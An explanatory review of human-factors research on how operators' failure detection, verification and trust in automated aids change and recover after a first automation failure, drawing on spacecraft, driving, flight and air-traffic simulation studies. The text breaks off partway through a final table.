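# How detection and trust recover after an operator notices the first automation failure

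## What counts as recovery after a first automation failure?

Researchers who study how people work with machines have long been interested in what people do when automation works well for a while and then makes a mistake. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes a typical case, a simulation run with 88 engineering students. The operator looks after a spacecraft's life-support system. When a valve blocks or a sensor breaks, a red light comes on, and a diagnostic aid names the cause and offers to carry out the repair. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and history graphs, or simply confirm it. The first five diagnoses are right, and the light turns green after each repair, but the sixth diagnosis is wrong. A wrong repair leaves the light red, and the operator has to run the affected subsystem by hand until a correct repair is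 complete.

The experiment stopped once the operator had accepted or rejected that sixth diagnosis. If the work had continued and the aid had given correct advice again, whether the operator "recovered" would depend on what we measure and what we compare it with.

### The basic terms

An automation failure occurs when an automated system gives wrong advice, acts wrongly or stops working. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) examined the first failure after repeated correct operation, comparing aids that give incorrect advice with aids that give no advice when they should. The spacecraft aid gives incorrect advice, and an operator who follows it makes a commission error. Reliability is the share of occasions on which the automation is correct, so an aid that gets five diagnoses right and one wrong has so far been about 83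 percent reliable.

People tend to detect or handle the first failure after a reliable run less well than later ones, a pattern called the first-failure effect. Wickens and Xu (2002) reviewed the literature in *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention* and separated the costs of the initial failure from those of subsequent ones. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain responses to the errors of automated agents, uses the same term for the first failure's strong anchoring effect on everything the person does with the system afterwards. Handling the first failure poorly and being influenced by it afterwards are separate effects, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

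Operators protect themselves from automation failures by verifying and monitoring. Verification means comparing a recommendation with the underlying information before accepting it, as when the spacecraft operator looks up the tank levels. Monitoring means watching an automated process for signs of trouble, as when a driver watches the road while the car steers. Operators are complacent if they check less than the system's reliability and the stakes warrant.

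Trust is the operator's attitude that the system can be depended on, and researchers usually measure it with a rating scale. Reliance is what the operator does, such as using the system, accepting its advice or leaving it unchecked. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, describe a chain in which beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or distrust an aid but follow it because checking would take minutes that other tasks need. Reliance also depends on confidence in one's own skill, since people with high confidence and little trust in the system tend towards manual control.

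Experiments support separating trust from reliance, although they disagree about which responds more readily to a change in reliability. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had 80 online participants judge whether a picture held more blue or more orange squares, showed them an automated aid's answer, and let them change their own. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent for half of the participants and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the rest. Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups. Reliance, measured by how often people switched to the aid's answer when it contradicted theirs, rose slightly in the first group and fell slightly in the second. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of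 trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that manipulated reliability and found instead that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as reliance, and that the correlation between trust and reliance across people was low on average. Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for recording what operators do.

### Detection, checking and trust can part ways

A first failure can therefore change how well the operator detects further failures, how much they check the system, and how far they trust it. Each of these changes may later reverse. Detection means recognising that the automation has failed, and researchers measure it by hit rate or response time.

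Trust and monitoring need not recover together. In the spacecraft simulation, operators who received a wrong diagnosis at the start slowly regained trust over the following blocks of work, but they kept checking more than operators who had seen no failure until the end of the session. In a driving simulator, monitoring returned to normal first. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had an automated car swerve hard towards the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time, and then drive normally again. Drivers watched the road more after the failure and soon went back to their videos, but their trust kept rising for longer. Ebinger and colleagues leave open whether attitude and behaviour really recover at different speeds or whether drivers simply adjust their gaze less gradually.

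A return to earlier behavior is only sometimes good, although the word "recovery" suggests improvement. If an operator has stopped using a good system after one mishap, a return of trust is welcome. But suppose the operator missed the first wrong diagnosis, caught the next one because the first had made them more careful, and missed another a month later. Detection has then returned to its old level, which was too low. Similarly, when checking falls back to its level before the failure, the operator has more time for other tasks but is again vulnerable to the kind of error that caused the trouble.

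### Recovery to what level?

The obvious baseline for recovery is the level of detection or trust just before the failure. A second is how many faults people detect, or how thoroughly they read the instruments, when they work without automation. A third is the level that the system's true reliability and the stakes warrant. The same data can count as recovery by one baseline but not by another, as an invented example shows.

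Suppose an operator works with a diagnostic aid that is right nine times in ten, and ten faults occur per shift. Checking a diagnosis takes one minute and always exposes a wrong one. A wrong repair would waste 30 minutes for six of the faults and 5 minutes for the other four. A check is worthwhile when the chance of an error multiplied by the time a wrong repair would waste exceeds the minute spent checking. For a serious fault the expected saving is 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes, so the operator should check. For a minor one it is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 minutes, so the operator should not. The warranted level is therefore six checks per shift. Without the aid, the operator would have to read the instruments for all ten faults. Suppose also that the aid first fails at the end of shift 1, and that the operator's checking runs as follows.

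| Shift | Diagnoses checked (of 10) | Against the level before the failure (3) | Against unaided work (10) | Against the warranted level (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | baseline | 7 below | 3 below |
| 2 | 10 | 7 above | equal | 4 above |
| 3 | 6 | 3 above | 4 below | equal |
| 4 | 3 | equal | 7 below | 3 below |

If the baseline is shift 1, checking counts as recovered in shift 4, when the operator is again skipping at least half of the serious faults. If the baseline is the warranted level of checking, the operator had it right in shift 3 and relapsed in shift 4. If the baseline is unaided work, checking has been declining since shift 2, although some of that decline is sensible because the aid is there to reduce checking.

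The example also bears on a dispute about how to identify complacency. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, report that some researchers infer complacency only when an error has occurred. Merritt and colleagues find this somewhat circular because the outcome then helps to define its own cause. Others compare the operator's monitoring with an optimal rate. By that standard, the invented operator was complacent in shift 1 whether or not the aid ever failed, but in shift 3 could let through a wrong diagnosis of a minor fault without being complacent. This comparison is the sounder test, but it requires an error rate and a set of costs, and outside a made-up example researchers often have to guess at both.

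Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and what the system can actually do calibration. An operator who thought the aid infallible, and now correctly thinks it is right nine times in ten, has permanently lost some trust but is better calibrated than before. The failure may also coincide with a change in what the system can do. Lee and See distinguish acute failures, such as a maintenance fault that someone repairs, from chronic ones, such as a software bug that remains. A full return of trust is appropriate after the repair, but not while the bug remains.

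Even "the level before the failure" is ambiguous, because trust often rises while the automation is working reliably. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* examined the signals that automated vehicles use to communicate with pedestrians. The mean trust rating was 4.75 before participants had used the signals, 5.32 after they had seen them work reliably, and 4.04 after malfunctions. A later rise to 4.75 would be a complete recovery relative to the first rating, but it would regain only 0.71 of the 1.28 points lost from the second, or 55 percent.

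### A failure has to be noticed

An operator can learn from an automation failure only if they know it happened. They may detect it directly, as when the spacecraft operator sees that the tank levels contradict the diagnosis. They may also notice a consequence, such as the light staying red, or get feedback about the error from a supervisor or an on-screen score. Without any of these, the experimenter records a failure that the operator doesn't know about.

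Such a gap can last a long time. Lee and See describe how the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. During that time, the crew had no new reason to distrust the system. Lee and See explain that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust may keep growing even while occasional faults occur.

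According to *Learning From the Slips of Others*, how much an automation error stands out is directly related to how trustworthy people find the system, and errors stand out most in tasks that people can easily do themselves. The link weakens where feedback is poor. Holland and colleagues suspect that their participants lacked the feedback they needed to judge their own performance, and think that supplying it would affect both trust and reliance. Trust does not always fall when errors occur. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, a 2025 experiment, trust ratings dropped after a block without errors and then rose after participants had worked through the failures. Such ratings cannot show whether people overlooked the failures or noticed and forgave them.

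Averages make the difficulty worse. If half of a group notices a failure and lowers its trust by four points, while the other half notices nothing and keeps the same level of trust, the group mean falls by two points, even though no individual's trust fell by that amount. The curve of the mean after the failure doesn't show how any individual recovered. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording who noticed the failure, and how, before they plot the results.

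### What each measure can miss

Researchers who want to follow trust closely ask for a rating after every trial or event. Ebinger and colleagues asked drivers one question over an intercom eight times in a drive of about 15 minutes, timing the ratings at 10 and 90 seconds after an event. Repeated ratings show both how trust drops and how it returns step by step. However, a single question is a crude measure that doesn't capture why people chose their rating, and the interruptions may prompt them to reconsider a system they would otherwise have stopped thinking about.

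Ratings after each block disturb the work less but can miss the point when trust is lowest. In the spacecraft simulation, participants rated the aid before each half-hour block and at the end of the session. Those who met a failure at the start next rated the aid after five more correct diagnoses, so their rating reflected both the trust they had lost and any they had regained. Those who met their first failure at the very end rated the aid before seeing another correct diagnosis. The two ratings appear on the same graph even though they were taken at different stages of losing and regaining trust.

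A single rating at the end is the weakest measure of how trust changes over time. Ebinger and colleagues attribute a contradiction in earlier work partly to the use of such a rating. Late failures appeared more damaging to trust in an experiment that used a questionnaire after the interaction, while early failures appeared more damaging in one that summed ratings made during it. Identical reactions can produce both results. Suppose a person gives ten ratings, normally 6, which drop to 3 at a failure and then return through 4 and 5 to 6. If the failure comes at the second rating, the final rating is 6 and the sum is 54. If it comes at the tenth, the final rating is 3 and the sum is 57. The late failure therefore looks worse by the final rating but better by the sum, even though trust dropped three points both times. When Ebinger and colleagues compared the ratings just before and just after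 the failure, trust had fallen by an average of 31 percent for early failures and 35 percent for late ones, a difference well within chance for two groups of 20.

Behavioural measures don't require researchers to ask operators anything, but they can also miss things. Eye tracking records continuously where a person looks, but researchers then divide the record into intervals. Ebinger and colleagues used one-minute intervals for failures of about 20 seconds, so a burst of attention and the return to the video could fall inside the same interval. The spacecraft simulation records checking in more detail, because each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and then remains visible for ten seconds. The computer can log exactly which of the necessary readings an operator opened before accepting a diagnosis. Operators who had an early failure opened more of the readings than those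 who did not, but the two groups did not differ reliably in decision time, so the log was the more sensitive measure. Opening a reading still does not prove that the operator took it in. When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 11 of the 88 participants followed it, and five of those 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

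## Are later failures detected better than the first?

Researchers can test whether people detect a second failure more readily than a first by following the same people through several failures, but those people also tire and gain practice along the way. A cleaner test compares two groups at the same point in the work, one facing its first failure and the other its second. The spacecraft simulation used this design, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report its full results in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

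### A second wrong diagnosis in the spacecraft simulation

According to Reichenbach and colleagues' earlier account of the experiment, the 88 students first spent about four hours learning the system and diagnosing faults by hand, then had to pass a test. They tried the aid in a short practice run in which it made no mistakes. The researchers warned them that the aid was reliable but not perfect and told them always to check its diagnoses. They also told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, so that nobody could guess when the session would really end.

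Every session ended with a wrong diagnosis. For half of the students, it was the first wrong one and came after 5 or 20 correct ones. The other half had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, followed by 5 or 20 correct ones. Even students who had accepted that early diagnosis learned from the red light that it was wrong. The table shows how many of the 22 students in each group followed the final wrong diagnosis.

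| Final wrong diagnosis was the student's | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 9 of 44 (20.5%) |
| second | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Commission errors were therefore less than a quarter as common on a second failure as on a first. The direction agrees with a 2008 experiment in which Bahner, Hueper and Manzey planted failures in training. But the result is based on only 11 errors. Manzey and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which gave a p-value below 0.03 but is only a rough approximation with so few errors. Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability of every possible split of the 11 errors between the two halves of the sample, gives p = 0.049. If one fewer student had made a commission error on a first failure, p would have been 0.09. The data are compatible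 with an early failure preventing between about 2 and 30 commission errors per hundred operators, so we can have some confidence in the direction of the effect but very little in its size.

Most of the difference comes from the short sessions. After 5 correct diagnoses there were six errors against none (p = 0.02), but after 20 there were three against two, which is no evidence of a difference. The protection may have worn off over the longer session, but the numbers are too small to establish this. An exact test of whether the advantage was larger in the short sessions gives p = 0.16. The first row of the table also fits poorly with the idea that a long run of correct advice makes people complacent. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were half as likely to follow their first wrong one as students who had seen only 5, although this difference is also within chance.

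The evidence on checking is stronger. Students whose session began with a wrong diagnosis opened 97.4 percent of the readings they needed to verify the later, correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0 percent for other students, and the difference lasted through all four blocks. This does not establish that more checking led students to catch the next failure, because the checking figures come only from the long sessions, where the early failure made almost no difference to errors. The drop in errors comes mainly from the short sessions, for which Manzey and colleagues report no checking figures.

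Trust followed a different course from checking. In the long sessions, students who had seen no failure trusted the aid increasingly over the first three blocks, but their trust fell to slightly below its starting level when the aid first failed. Students who saw a failure at the start lost trust sharply. Their trust was still reduced five correct diagnoses later, then rose slowly over the next ten without reaching the other group's level. It fell again after the second failure, but by less than after the first. Manzey and colleagues conclude that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure. That figure is approximate because the last rating before the second failure came after 15.

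### Looking but not seeing

More checking may not help if operators do not take in the readings they open. Manzey and colleagues had seen this problem in an earlier experiment with the same simulator, in which 42 students worked with an aid that gave one wrong diagnosis. Eighteen students followed that diagnosis, although 11 of them had opened every reading that contradicted it. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it had spent the same time per reading as when the aid was right.

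In the 88-student experiment, the researchers asked students right after their final decision what they had looked at and how the readings related. Of the five who followed the wrong diagnosis despite opening everything they needed to check it, only one could report the contradictory readings correctly, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid anyway. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although the screen had shown a much lower one. The fifth could not recall how two of the readings related. Among the 77 students who had rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

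Manzey and colleagues use "looking but not seeing" to describe an operator who checks the information but no longer processes it. The evidence is only suggestive because it rests on what four people remembered, and someone who has just accepted a diagnosis may misremember a reading so that it fits. An early failure could reduce errors by making people check more completely or by making them pay more attention to what they check. The experiment cannot separate these effects because the results do not break down the kinds of error by whether students were meeting their first or second wrong diagnosis.

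Practice may also explain the improvement. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, an experiment on car automation that fails without warning, notes that people who repeatedly meet a few kinds of failure may become highly practised at responding to them. One early failure gives much less practice, but students who met one had already worked through a fault in which the readings contradicted the aid. Those who accepted the wrong diagnosis then had to find the right repair while running the subsystem by hand. Students who met an early failure may have done better later because they were warier of the aid or because they had become better at diagnosis. Knowing that the aid could be wrong cannot alone explain the difference, because the researchers had told everyone so.

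### Do more failures bring more improvement?

Operators might detect later failures better than the first because they have learned from earlier ones, but few experiments report detection failure by failure, which would be the direct way to find out. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) summarises one experiment on engagement decisions in which performance was poor when the automation first failed. The summary includes the claim that performance could improve as operators adjust how much they rely on the automation, but no figures for later failures.

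Experiments that vary how often the automation fails offer indirect evidence. In their 2002 review, Wickens and Xu found a relatively weak link between how reliable automation is and how much people's performance suffers when it fails. If each failure made people better at catching the next, the link should be strong, because performance should suffer less per failure when the automation is unreliable.

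In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants watched three automated displays that were right 70, 85 and 95 percent of the time. The least reliable display went wrong six times as often as the most reliable one, but participants were about equally good at detecting failures on all three. They also divided their gaze about equally among the displays. The paper suggests that people start with one level of trust for the whole system. If so, a failure on one display could also have made people more careful with the other two, and comparing the displays would not show this benefit.

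The results look different when some failures are compared with none. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, people searched a simulated landscape for targets while a display pointed some of them out. The cues helped them find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. People overlooked fewer unexpected targets when the cues were 75 percent reliable than when they were always right. Perhaps the first visible failure matters most and later ones add less. That would fit both the spacecraft simulation and the three displays, although the tasks differ too much to settle the question.

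### Operators who go on missing failures

Repeated failures do not always improve detection. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people a flight simulation in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while automation watched for malfunctions in other systems. The automation missed some malfunctions, which people had to catch themselves. For some people the automation's reliability stayed the same, while for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the missed malfunctions than those with alternating reliability.

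*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail how 24 adults did on this kind of task. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, each of which appeared as a shift in the pointer of one of four gauges. The automation handled 14 of them at high reliability and 9 at low reliability, leaving the person 2 or 7 to detect. Over the first ten blocks, people with constant reliability therefore had either 20 or 70 chances to learn that the automation missed malfunctions.

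Detection stayed poor in both cases, with no significant difference between them. The people with alternating reliability had 45 chances to detect a failure, and their detection rate rose above 80 percent after the fourth block. The number of failures therefore cannot explain the difference between the groups. Skill cannot explain it either, because both groups had detected malfunctions equally well when they did the whole task by hand.

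The researchers switched the automation off for the last two blocks, leaving all 16 malfunctions in each block to the person. People who had worked with automation of constant reliability then improved, but they still did not catch up with the others.

Parasuraman and colleagues explain the result with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, a fixed view that people form when they first encounter a device and that strengthens each time it behaves the same way. In their account, this view never becomes fixed when the automation's behaviour changes. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure what people believed about the automation.

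The lack of feedback about missed malfunctions may also help to explain why people did not learn as the spacecraft operators apparently did. When people caught a malfunction, the pointer jumped back to the centre and stayed still for a moment. When they missed one, the simulation corrected it after ten seconds, with no signal like the spacecraft's red light to show what they had overlooked. They knew from the instructions, and from the malfunctions they did catch, that the automation was imperfect, but they could easily have underestimated how many malfunctions they were missing.

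The other is competition for attention. In a second experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, watching the gauges was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The persistent misses therefore depended on having other work to do.

An operator who overlooks the first failure in a session learns nothing from it, and in effect responds to the second as if the automation had not failed before. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023), 73 people watched three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two mistakes, missing one target and raising one false alarm. Only 34 percent of participants caught the missed target, while 67 percent caught the false alarm. Trust fell among people who detected the failures and rose among people who did not.

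The kind of failure also matters when comparing a first failure with a second. In these figures, people caught the false alarm about twice as often as the missed target. If an experiment always put the missed target first, detection would appear to improve greatly even if nobody had learned anything, and it would appear to decline if the order were reversed. In the experiment with three displays, participants likewise overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. The spacecraft simulation avoids this problem because it compares first and second failures of the same general kind (wrong diagnoses) at the same point in the session.

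### When the next failure follows closely

An operator who has just noticed a failure may be more suspicious but also busier. Working out what went wrong leaves less attention for anything else, so the operator can be slower to respond to a second failure, which researchers call cognitive lock-up. In *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, 85 people monitored automated aircraft functions, and some of them faced another failure after the initial one. Reactions to these consecutive failures were slower than reactions to initial ones.

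The delay was shorter for people with better working memory and sustained attention. They reacted somewhat faster to initial failures, and their advantage was larger for consecutive ones. We would expect this if the delay comes from having to keep one problem in mind while taking up another. Earlier research had found that lock-up also depends on time pressure and on the information the automation gives the operator about the failure.

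However, an operator who reacts slowly to the second failure may have noticed it at once and decided to finish dealing with the first. This can be sensible if the first is more urgent, so reaction time alone does not show whether lock-up is a mistake.

Lock-up is compatible with the results from the spacecraft simulation because the timing was very different. The spacecraft students dealt with about five faults per half-hour, and those who had met an early failure saw at least five correct diagnoses before the next wrong one, so they had time to finish the repair and return to normal work. If the aid had failed again during the 60 seconds that a repair takes, having seen the first failure might not have helped them much. Nobody appears to have varied the gap between failures from seconds to hours in one task, so it is not known how long after a failure operators stop being distracted and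 become more careful.

### A second unexpected event on the runway

*Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment* reports a NASA experiment by Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues on whether missing one unexpected event helps people notice another. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something clearly visible but unexpected because attention is elsewhere. Sixty non-pilots each completed the last five minutes of a simulated landing twice. The unexpected events were runway hazards, not automation failures, but the groups differed in whether automation handled the flight path and speed, the speed only, or neither.

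About ten seconds before the end of the first landing, a truck drove onto the runway. In the second landing, a small plane flew across just above the runway. The screens went blank before touchdown, and the researchers then asked participants whether they had seen anything on or above the runway.

| Flying | Missed the truck (of 20) | Missed the plane (of 20) | Missed the truck but saw the plane | Saw the truck but missed the plane |
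|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 17 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Partly automated | 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Manual | 15 | 14 | 2 | 1 |

Overall, the miss rate fell from 70 percent for the truck to 50 percent for the plane. Fifteen people missed the truck but noticed the plane, and three did the reverse, a split unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.008, exact test). But most people had the same result both times. Of the 42 who missed the truck, 27 also missed the plane, even though the questions after the first landing had made it obvious that things on the runway mattered.

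Everyone saw the truck first and the plane second, so some of the overall improvement may have come from the plane being easier to see. That does not easily explain why people with full automation improved so much more than people flying by hand. Kennedy and colleagues argue that people who only had to monitor had spare attention and used it once they knew what to look for. The participants' workload ratings support this. People with full automation rated the second landing as more demanding and said they put more effort into it, while workload ratings fell in the other two groups. People flying by hand had little attention left to redirect, so learning about the hazard hardly helped them.

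The same explanation fits the flight simulation with the gauges, where people missed failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel but caught them when monitoring was their only task. After noticing a failure, people know where to direct their attention, but they can still miss later failures if other tasks take up too much of it.

The NASA questions were much stronger hints than most operators get after a failure. They also came immediately before the second landing, so the results provide little evidence of how long the improvement lasts.

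### How fast detection improves, and whether it reaches the manual level

One noticed failure can improve detection within half an hour. The best evidence comes from the short spacecraft sessions, where no student followed the second wrong diagnosis, which came after five correct ones. By the end of the two-hour sessions, the advantage was no longer clear, but the data are too sparse to tell whether it had faded. None of these experiments measured detection days or months after a failure, which is the time scale that matters for someone who works with a reliable system every day.

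It is harder to say whether people then do as well as they would without automation. In the earlier spacecraft experiment, 14 students diagnosed every fault by hand, and 13 of them correctly identified the fault that the aid misdiagnosed for everyone else, an error rate of 7 percent. Among the 42 students with an aid, 43 percent followed the wrong diagnosis. The 4.5 percent error rate on a second failure in the later experiment is close to the manual rate, but this does not establish that one failure removed the whole disadvantage of using the aid.

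The comparison is weak, however. One error among 14 people is compatible with a true error rate of up to about a third. The error rate on first failures also differed between the experiments, at 43 percent in the earlier one and 20.5 percent in the later one. The later experiment used only the most automated version of the aid, but 36 percent of the people who used that version in the earlier experiment followed the wrong diagnosis. The low error rate on second failures may partly reflect whatever made the later experiment easier.

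Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, compared detection of a first and a later failure in a single experiment. Forty students watched 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours and looked for conflicts, which were pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half of the students had an aid that pointed out conflicts. The aid missed two, one in the first half-hour and one near the end. The other half watched the same traffic without an aid. The table shows how long each group took on average to detect the two conflicts that the aid missed.

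| | First conflict | Second conflict |
|---|---|---|
| With the aid | 28.2 seconds | 26.0 seconds |
| Without the aid | 14.1 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

At the first failure, people with the aid took twice as long to detect the conflict as people without it. At the second, the difference was only about two seconds and was no longer statistically significant. Little of this change was recovery, because the gap shrank mostly when people without the aid became 9.8 seconds slower, while people with it became only 2.2 seconds faster. Everyone detected the first conflict, but 5 of the 20 people with the aid and 4 of the 20 without it missed the second.

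The early failure may still have helped. Two hours of searching the screen tired the unaided group, and the aided group might have slowed down just as much if the aid's first failure had not made them more careful. But the aid may also have spared them some of that tiring work. To separate these explanations, Thackray and Touchstone would have needed another group whose aid worked perfectly until the final conflict, like the spacecraft students whose first wrong diagnosis came at the end.

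## How long do people keep checking more closely?

After a failure, operators in the spacecraft simulation checked more closely throughout the two-hour session, even as their trust slowly recovered. In Ebinger and colleagues' driving simulator, the extra checking stopped within minutes, while trust was still recovering.

### Drivers who went back to their videos

Ebinger and colleagues recruited 40 people with little or no experience of automated driving. Each completed three drives of about 15 minutes on the same 33 kilometres of simulated highway. The car kept its lane and speed by itself, and drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet, but they remained responsible for safety. Nobody told them what the system could not do. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how they divided their gaze between the video and the road.

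The first drive was sunny and uneventful. The second had heavy rain, poor visibility and four slight swerves towards the lane marking, and drivers believed that half of their pay depended on how well it went. Average trust fell from 5.72 in the first drive to 3.77 in the second, on the seven-point scale. The share of time drivers spent looking at the video fell from 42 to 27 percent, and they took over the steering 3.3 times per drive, up from 1.3. Both trust and gaze could therefore still have risen or fallen considerably.

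The failures came in the third drive. For half of the drivers, the car swerved hard towards the next lane about two minutes after the start and again a little over two minutes later. For the other half, the same two swerves began about ten minutes into the drive. Only the early group had much time left afterwards, about 11 minutes, so the recovery curves use data from 20 people for trust and 19 for gaze.

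Trust in the early group fell significantly after the first swerve. It was rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it kept rising until the sixth of the eight ratings. Ebinger and colleagues conclude that trust recovered fully. Monitoring rose around the failure and fell back just as quickly, and by the end of the drive it did not differ significantly from its level at the start.

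"Fully" here means back to the starting level. Trust tends to rise during a drive without faults, so these drivers may still have trusted the car less than they would have without the swerves. The late group's car drove faultlessly for the first ten minutes, so that group could have shown how large the gap was, but Ebinger and colleagues compare the two groups only on how far trust dropped. They found no significant difference, though the comparison is imprecise. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −12 to +19 percentage points for how much more trust fell after late failures than after early ones. Late failures could therefore reduce trust a good deal more than early ones, or somewhat less.

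A driver who looks up while the car is swerving is responding to the failure. Extra checking would mean watching the road more once the car was driving normally again, and the gaze results show little sign of that. But with 19 people and one-minute averages, the study could easily have missed a small lasting increase.

The hard swerves weren't entirely new to the drivers either. Everyone had already experienced slight swerves in the rain and may have seen the hard ones as more of the same. Ebinger and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, but we can't know how seriously drivers took it. The second failure also came before the effects of the first had settled, so the curves show recovery from a pair of failures.

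### Why checking lasted in one simulator and not in the other

The driving task differs from Manzey and colleagues' spacecraft task in so many ways that no single comparison can explain the contrast, but some explanations are better supported than others.

The measure may explain part of this persistence. Even the spacecraft students who had met no early failure opened more than 90 percent of the readings they needed, so a badly shaken operator and a mildly cautious one would both score close to 100 percent, and caution could fade for quite a while before the score dropped. However, closer checking also persisted in an experiment with the same simulator where the scores were nowhere near a limit. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey counted how many readings students opened in the two minutes before each fault, when the aid was reporting that all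 was well. Students who had seen the aid overlook faults in training opened 19.1 readings per minute, and students who had only heard that it might do so opened 14.4. The gap did not change significantly over the first nine faults, but with 23 students, the experiment could have detected only a large change.

Instructions may also have played a part. The spacecraft students were told to check every diagnosis, while the drivers were allowed to watch videos. The instructions may explain why neither group of spacecraft students drifted far from full checking, but they cannot explain why one group checked more than the other, because both groups received the same ones.

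Telling people about errors can change how they check as well as how much. *Check the box!* tested this in personnel selection with AI advice. In the first task, participants warned about system errors clicked on one set of detailed information an average of 22 times, compared with 12 in the control group. But they spent only about half as long on the level containing those details (121 seconds against 234). These figures vary widely between participants, and they concern responses to a warning, not to a failure participants had experienced.

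The difference may arise because checking is easier for the spacecraft students, who open a reading with one click, than for the drivers, who have to give up the video to watch the road. The mere presence of competing tasks cannot explain the difference, because both simulators had them. In the version that Bahner and colleagues used, the students also had to record a value every minute and click on a symbol that appeared at unpredictable moments. Competing tasks still matter in general, as *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

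A more promising explanation is that the failures differed in how easily people could notice them without checking. A wrong diagnosis looks like a right one until the operator opens the readings. A car that swerves hard for 20 seconds may catch the driver's eye even during a video, so the driver has less to gain from looking up in advance. This would make the quick return to the video understandable, but it would still be unsafe at highway speed. The spacecraft task also gives operators a natural moment to check, because they have to accept or reject each diagnosis. Drivers have no such prompt and must repeatedly decide for themselves to look away from something more interesting than the road.

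Drivers' understanding of the cause does less to explain the contrast between trust and monitoring. Ebinger and colleagues argue that trust returns slowly because drivers have to fit the failure into their understanding of how the system works (their mental model). They therefore predicted that monitoring would also return slowly to its earlier level, but it returned faster than that. Some drivers may have concluded that the swerving was over and that they could stop watching, even though they still felt uneasy about the car. The study did not measure what drivers thought had gone wrong, so it cannot confirm this.

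Finally, closer checking may fade with the number of successes a person has seen rather than with time. In that case, the two experiments conflict less than they appear to. The spacecraft students received about 20 correct diagnoses in two hours, while a driver who glances at the road every few seconds sees the car driving properly far more often than that in 11 minutes.

### Checking event by event

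In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) recorded how checking changed over an hour in a simulated farm vehicle. The 120 participants, half aged 18 to 24 and half aged 65 to 75, used arrow keys to keep a drifting square from reaching the edge of a box, while an automated system sounded an alarm when it detected a deer. Participants could check the system by holding down the space bar, which showed them the view outside but disabled the other keys. The average look lasted 0.87 seconds, and the square could reach the edge in less than 1.5 seconds, so each look risked letting it get there.

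Sanchez divided the hour into 240 intervals of 15 seconds, and the system was wrong in 11 of them. Half the participants had ten false alarms and then one miss, and the other half had ten misses and then one false alarm. Depending on the participant, the errors were spread throughout the hour or came only in the first or second half. A message on the screen announced each collision, so people soon learned about errors they had failed to catch. They had also seen one error of each kind during practice, so no error in the main session was their first.

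When all the errors came in the second half, checking declined and then rose again. Among younger adults in the group that later experienced misses, the share who looked outside between alarms fell from about 70 to 13 percent over the faultless half-hour, then rose from about 26 to 67 percent as the misses accumulated. These percentages are approximate because they come from lines that Sanchez fitted to the behaviour of only ten people per group.

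A single error made much less difference. In the interval after the first miss, only one more person in ten looked outside than in the interval before. The collision message appeared over the outside view for 15 seconds, so looking may have seemed pointless. But Sanchez compared checking before and after every error and found no consistent jump. Caution grew gradually over many errors, which makes it harder to say when a period of closer checking begins or ends.

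For some participants, the system made all its errors in the first half. Their checking in the second half shows how long the caution lasted once the system was working perfectly. The table gives the approximate share of younger adults who checked at the start and end of the second half-hour, again from the fitted lines.

| Main kind of error in the first half-hour | Looked outside during alarms | Looked outside between alarms |
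|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 68% → 60% | 15% → 25% |
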